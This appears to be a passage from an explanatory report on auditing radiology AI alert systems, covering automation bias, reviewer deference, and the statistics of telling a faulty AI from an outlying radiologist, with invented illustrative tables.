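| Alerts per 100 scans at each site | The rate suddenly doubles | Changes in software, scanners or patients |
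| Scans without an AI result | The number rises | A technical fault |

The experiment with students showed that a prompt can work even when the reasons entered are boilerplate, but a hospital can't use such reasons to find out why alerts are wrong. Each quarter, someone should check about 20 reasons against the images and rewrite the list of codes if many don't fit.

Experts can check a small sample of accepted alerts to tell whether radiologists have learned or are showing automation bias. In the invented example above, one of the 88 alerts accepted in the second year would be false if radiologists had learned, and nine would be false if they had deferred to the AI. A sample of 50 accepted alerts would therefore contain about one false alert in the first case and about five in the second. Checking the sample would take roughly eight hours, and the result would need confirming in the next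 quarter because the difference is so small.

A reviewer who always sides with the radiologist may still be fair. If the radiologist is right in 85.6% of AI-only cases, as at Northwell, a fair reviewer has a 21% chance of backing the radiologist ten times in a row and a 4% chance of doing so 20 times. In the study by Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues, the reviewer almost never sided with the software, though 340 of the 546 discordant scans involved nodules important enough to need action. The software may have been wrong that often, or the reviewer may have deferred to the radiologist's report. A hospital can check its own reviewers for deference by sending some of the same cases to another reviewer who doesn't know the first ruling.

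Each delay needs to be reviewed individually because there are few corrections. Northwell's 26 missed clots amount to about four a quarter, so an average can hide one correction that took two weeks. If calls to the treating doctor stay quick while addenda slow down, the radiologists may be disagreeing about the findings or putting off the paperwork.

The scheme can also wear clinicians down without this showing in the accuracy figures, but a short yearly survey can detect it. In Del Gaizo's survey, 32% of the radiologists said they felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the AI, and 31% said frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions.

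### Telling a faulty AI from an outlying clinician

Harvey's rule of thumb, reported by Carey, is to suspect the AI when everyone disagrees with it and the radiologist when only one does. Here is an invented example in which five radiologists each receive 50 alerts in a quarter:

| Radiologist | Alerts rejected, ordinary quarter | Alerts rejected, faulty AI | Alerts rejected, one outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
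| A | 8 | 21 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 19 | 9 |
| C | 9 | 23 | 24 |
| D | 7 | 20 | 8 |
| E | 10 | 22 | 7 |

Even a pattern this clear can mislead, because Radiologist C may work at the only site with an older scanner that causes false alarms. The AI would then be at fault, although only she disagrees with it. The hospital should therefore compare sites and scanners before it compares people. When all the radiologists reject many alerts, experts should check a sample of them, because the whole department may share a habit of dismissing small clots. If the AI is faulty, someone needs the authority to switch it off. At the same congress session, Morozov argued for a governance committee with that power.

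In practice, radiologists rarely receive enough alerts for a fair comparison. With ten alerts each and the 16% rejection rate used earlier, chance alone would make two or three of 40 equally good radiologists reject at least four, and a ranking would put them at the bottom. More alerts narrow the range that chance can produce:

| Alerts per radiologist | Rejection rates that chance would usually produce |
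|---|---|
| 10 | 0% to 40% |
| 50 | 6% to 26% |
| 200 | 11% to 21% |

The radiologists studied by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues received an average of about 15 clot alerts each over five years, far too few to rank individuals.

Breast screening has the same problem. Burnside, Lin and colleagues (2014), in *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance*, calculated that a radiologist with a typical cancer detection rate has to read 2,770 mammograms to show with confidence that the rate is adequate. Showing the same for the recall rate takes only 120, because recalls are much more common than cancers. Two of the four radiologists they followed fell below a published minimum detection rate in at least one year, but all four were adequate over three years combined. *Using Consistently Low Performance to Identify Low-Quality Physician Groups* found that, on some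 measures, a single year's data would label medical groups as poor purely by chance.

*Ensuring radiology reporting quality across a national lung cancer screening program* (Babar, Selby and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious rule, used by a British company that reports about 85% of the scans in England's national lung-screening programme. The company treats radiologists as outliers only if they have read at least 125 scans in a quarter and exceeded the same referral limit two quarters in a row. An expert then re-reads their last 25 cases of the relevant kind. If chance alone flagged 5% of radiologists each quarter, requiring two quarters in a row would reduce that to 0.25%, or fewer than one of the company's 136 regular reporters.

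That calculation assumes the two quarters are independent, but a radiologist whose patients are sicker than average will probably see similar patients in the next quarter. Babar and colleagues also report that flagged radiologists tended to return to normal rates after the re-reading and feedback. Many would have done so anyway, since an unusually high quarter is often followed by an ordinary one. The re-reading is the most useful part of the rule because it examines the decisions themselves, but it is imprecise. If the expert agrees with 80% of 25 cases, the true agreement rate could be about 18 percentage points higher or lower.

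For AI alerts, a shared test set would be fairer than a ranking. Every radiologist would read the same past scans, including many true and many false alerts, so differences in patients and scanners would not affect the comparison. England's lung-screening programme already requires radiologists to take such a test each year. A radiologist probably needs training if she rejects many true alerts on the test and an expert also judges her own recent rejections wrong. If she does well on both, she may simply have received more false alerts than her colleagues.
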